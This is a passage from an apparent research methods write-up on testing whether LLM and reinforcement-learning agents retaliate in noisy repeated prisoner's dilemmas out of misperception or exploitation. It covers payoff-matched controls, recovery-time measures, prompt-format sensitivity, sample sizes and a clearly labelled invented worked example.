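An agent that cooperates more when intentions are shown may have stopped mistaking accidents for attacks, or cooperation may have become the better choice. To show how much the second possibility matters, the next table gives the expected points per game against a partner who is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or always defect. Tit-for-tat players copy their opponent's chosen moves when they can see them and the realised moves otherwise.

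| | Ratio 1.5, hidden | Ratio 1.5, shown | Ratio 4, hidden | Ratio 4, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1.6 | 3.3 | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Constant defection | 3.1 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

At a ratio of 1.5, showing intentions reverses the order, and people had a cooperative equilibrium only when intentions were shown. At a ratio of 4, tit-for-tat is ahead and cooperative equilibria exist whether or not intentions are shown. This makes the comparison cleaner, though not perfectly clean, because tit-for-tat's lead still grows from about 5 points to about 14.

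The accident test resolves most of the remaining ambiguity between misperception and exploitation. Its program ignores chosen moves, so hiding or showing intentions changes only the agent's information about the program, not the consequences of the agent's own moves.

The lower ratio is still worth running. If showing intentions raises cooperation at 1.5 but changes nothing at 4 or in the accident test, the agent is probably responding to incentives. Arechar and colleagues similarly found that announcing intentions helped people only where the payoff from cooperation was already high enough.

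### Matching the payoffs and the instructions

Errors also change what cooperation is worth. Rand and colleagues used the same payoff table with and without errors, so their error-free games offered slightly higher stakes. An experimenter can remove this difference by giving the error-free game the expected payoffs of the noisy one, shown here for b = 8 and c = 2:

| Player's choice, partner's choice | Noisy game, before errors | Noisy game, expected | Matched error-free game |
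|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 6 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 8 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In theory, the matched game and the game with shown intentions then give players the same reasons to cooperate. But a language model may react to the numbers themselves. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same constant, which leaves the incentives unchanged. This changed how often all five models in their main analysis cooperated. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91% across ten scales.

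Two error-free controls are therefore better than one. The first keeps the payoffs shown to the agent in the noisy game, and the second keeps that game's expected payoffs. If they give different results, the agent is sensitive to how the payoffs are written. Comparing hidden with shown intentions avoids this problem because both conditions use the same payoff table.

Agents should know the error rate, as people did in the original experiment. Otherwise, an agent that retaliates too much may only have underestimated how common accidents are. A language model can read the rate in its prompt, while a reinforcement-learning agent has to receive it as an input or learn it from experience. Only the number in the prompt should change between conditions, because adding a sentence about mistakes made GPT-4 resume cooperating in Akata and colleagues' error-free game.

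The prompt should also state the probability that the game continues, and this probability should stay the same throughout. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found that agents played erratically when they weren't told how many rounds to expect, as if switching at random between short-term and long-term goals. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports that most models had their highest earnings in a repeated trust game when its expected length was about 13 rounds, and that longer games affected different models differently.

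### What to measure

Because some realised defections are accidents, the main count should be of chosen defections, with realised defections alongside.

The analysis should also sort chosen defections by what came before them. *Interactive Benchmarks* defines a "betrayal rate" as how often a model defects after its partner cooperated in the last round. In a noisy game, this would include defections by a Grim player who is still punishing an old accident. A stricter measure counts a defection as unprovoked only if the partner has not yet defected in that game, whether by choice or by accident.

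The experimenter can define leniency and forgiveness as Fudenberg and colleagues did, but report them separately for the partner's accidental and deliberate defections. When intentions are hidden, an agent should respond the same way to both kinds of defection if the visible histories are identical. If it doesn't, the experimenter has probably leaked the partner's intended choices, perhaps through a badly written game record.

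Recovery time is the number of rounds after the accident before both players choose to cooperate twice in a row. In the accident test, an agent that does not retaliate recovers in zero rounds. An agent that retaliates once and then ignores the program's retaliation takes two. An agent that plays tit-for-tat alternates defections with the program until another error occurs.

Further errors would make recovery times hard to interpret, so the computer can draw the errors in advance and use only sequences with none in the five rounds after the accident. About one sequence in four meets this condition. The agent cannot detect this selection.

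Many games would also end too soon. With a continuation probability of 7/8, only about half of the games that reach round 5 also reach round 10. Agents could instead play in blocks of 20 rounds and learn at the end of each block whether the game had ended, and in which round. Only points earned up to that round would count, so their incentives would not change. Games without a recovery stay in the data as "not recovered within five rounds", since dropping them would make the agents look more forgiving than they are.

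Fixed opening rounds also give the agent the same history in both conditions, so a difference in how people treat it can't look like a change in its strategy. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played the repeated game with an AI under different communication rules. The strategy that researchers inferred for the AI changed with the rules, but only because people treated it differently.

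### A worked example with invented data

All the figures in this table are invented. They describe two imaginary agents at a benefit-cost ratio of 4, with 100 games in each test and condition.

| | Agent X, hidden | Agent X, shown | Agent Y, hidden | Agent Y, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation between two copies | 58% | 81% | 57% | 61% |
| Accident test: games with retaliation in round 6 | 62 | 14 | 40 | 36 |
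| Accident test: games recovered within five rounds | 45 | 92 | 66 | 69 |
| No-punishment test: chosen defections, rounds 1–10 | 4% | 3% | 18% | 19% |
| No-punishment test: chosen defections, rounds 11–20 | 5% | 4% | 47% | 45% |
| Unprovoked defections against tit-for-tat | 5% | 4% | 9% | 8% |

When intentions are hidden, the agents cooperate almost equally often, so an experimenter who looked only at the first figure in each pair would think the agents were alike.

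Agent X retaliates mostly because it mistakes accidental defections for deliberate ones, a spiral failure in Jervis's terms. When it can see that a defection was accidental, it retaliates in 14 games instead of 62, a fall of 48 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 12. It also recovers within five rounds about twice as often. It hardly ever exploits a partner who never punishes.

Agent Y mostly exploits. It defects more and more against a partner who lets it, whether or not its choices are visible, but seldom defects without provocation against tit-for-tat, which would punish it. This pattern is typical of a deterrence failure. Showing intentions reduces its retaliation by only 4 points, give or take about 13, so a modest effect is still possible.

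Agent Y still retaliates against 36 of 100 defections that it can see were accidents, which exploitation doesn't explain. The agent may be like the punitive players in Rand and colleagues' experiment, or it may be ignoring the extra information. Asking it whether its partner had meant to defect would help show which.

### When a language model's own inconsistency looks like noise

A language model may depart from its usual rule even when the game carries out every move correctly. Han and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They compared models' moves in ten-round games with four simple rules, including tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, and counted the rounds that departed from whichever rule fitted best. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 7.3% to 21.2% of rounds.

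They warn against reading too much into these figures. A model may defect near the end because the game is about to finish, and a model that perfectly follows a different rule would also seem inconsistent.

If the departures were random slips at rate s, they would combine with the game's error rate ε to give a total rate of unexpected moves of ε + s − 2εs. With ε = 1/8, a partner would face unexpected moves 18% to 28% of the time instead of 12.5%.

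Showing players each other's intended actions reveals when noise has changed an action, but not when a player has chosen the wrong action by mistake. If a model following a cooperative rule chooses defection by mistake, its partner sees a deliberate defection. An inconsistent model can therefore look exploitative, and conflicts caused by misreading a partner's behavior can continue even when every choice is visible.

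The experimenter can estimate how often the model slips by giving it the same history many times, as Pal and colleagues did. It also helps to compare partners that punish with partners that don't, because slips should be about equally common with both, while exploitation should be more common with partners that don't punish. In the invented data, Agent X's defections look like slips and Agent Y's do not.

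Missing answers can create the same false impression. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes software that recorded an empty reply as a defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this affected 1,498 of the 1,920 entries for one model, Kimi K2. An empty reply is no evidence of what a model intended, so it should be recorded as missing.

Slow recovery may also come from habit. In all five of Han and colleagues' main models, the next move depended more on the model's own last move than on its partner's. An experimenter can test for this by changing one of the agent's defections to cooperation during a conflict. An agent that mainly repeats its own last move will tend to cooperate next, even if its partner has just defected.

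### Prompt format and familiarity with the game

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gave pairs of GPT-5.2 agents the same instruction to play strategically, but in different formats. The agents cooperated 98% of the time with one format and 23% with another, a gap of 75 points. How the game was described and how past rounds were presented had smaller effects, which varied between models. By comparison with the 75-point gap, showing intentions to people at a ratio of 4 raised cooperation by 16 points.

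Showing intentions adds text to the game record, and that extra text could itself affect how agents play. The record for hidden intentions should therefore have the same extra column, filled with "not shown". The experimenter should also repeat the comparison with several prompt formats. Cooperation may vary by format, but showing intentions should reduce retaliation in all of them.

This problem may affect the tests with programmed partners less. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average when it played fixed programs, compared with 75 points when it played a copy of itself. The format also had a larger effect on two of the other three models when they played copies, but it had a smaller effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

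In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues argue that claims about why something happens need stronger checks than exploratory results. A conclusion about what causes retaliation is a claim of this kind. Ye and colleagues propose publishing an audit card with each study. For this design, the card would list the formats, models and payoff scales tested, and which results changed.

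A model's familiarity with the game is harder to remove. A model that recognises the prisoner's dilemma may retaliate because tit-for-tat appeared in its training data, without forming any view of its partner. The prompt in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* did not name the game, but a model can still recognise the payoffs, and Willis and colleagues' models seemed to recognise games even when they were disguised. The belief question is a better safeguard than hiding the game's identity, because if an agent says that a defection was an accident and still punishes it, misreading can't be the reason. The experimenter should ask this question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that answering it doesn't affect the agent's next move.

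### Counting independent runs

One hundred games of 20 rounds give 2,000 choices by an agent, but the choices are not independent, because a single accident can determine the rest of a game. If choices within a game have a correlation of 0.5, then 20 of them carry about as much information as two independent ones. Han and colleagues therefore resampled whole games when calculating their margins of error, and Ye and colleagues treated each run as one observation.

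Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, which is enough to detect a difference of 75 points but not a small one. If cooperation rates vary between games with a standard deviation of 35 points, 30 games per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 25 points. The same chance of detecting the 16-point difference found in people would require about 75 games per condition.

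Running more games with one model and one prompt doesn't show how another model would behave. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the unit of analysis is the training run, because a thousand games played by one trained agent all reflect what that agent happened to learn.

### When to retrain the agents

A language model can read that its partner's defection was an accident, so the experimenter can test the same fixed model in every condition. But a reinforcement-learning agent trained with hidden intentions has never learned what an input showing intentions means. If it keeps retaliating when intentions are shown, this might look like exploitation even though the agent can't use the information.

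Such agents need training in which intentions are shown, and how to train them depends on the question. To learn what behaviour each environment produces, the experimenter trains separate agents from scratch in each condition. Their partners learn too, so the result combines the effects of better information and different incentives.

To isolate the effect of seeing intentions, an experimenter can train a single agent on a mixture of games, half with intentions shown and half with them hidden. The agent's partners should be programs that respond only to realised moves, so that showing intentions changes what the agent observes but not how its partners play. The experimenter then turns off all learning and exploration and gives the trained agent the accident test in both conditions.

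Training should continue until the agents' behaviour stops changing, and each condition needs several runs with different random starts. Agents may learn more slowly when intentions are hidden, as people did. If every agent trained for the same number of rounds, the experimenter might compare agents that had finished learning with agents that were still learning, and mistake slow learning for a hostile strategy.

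Training some agents with intentions shown and others with intentions hidden can also show whether the effects of training last. Both groups can take the accident test with intentions hidden. The agents trained with intentions shown may retaliate more, because they never needed to give a partner the benefit of the doubt during training.
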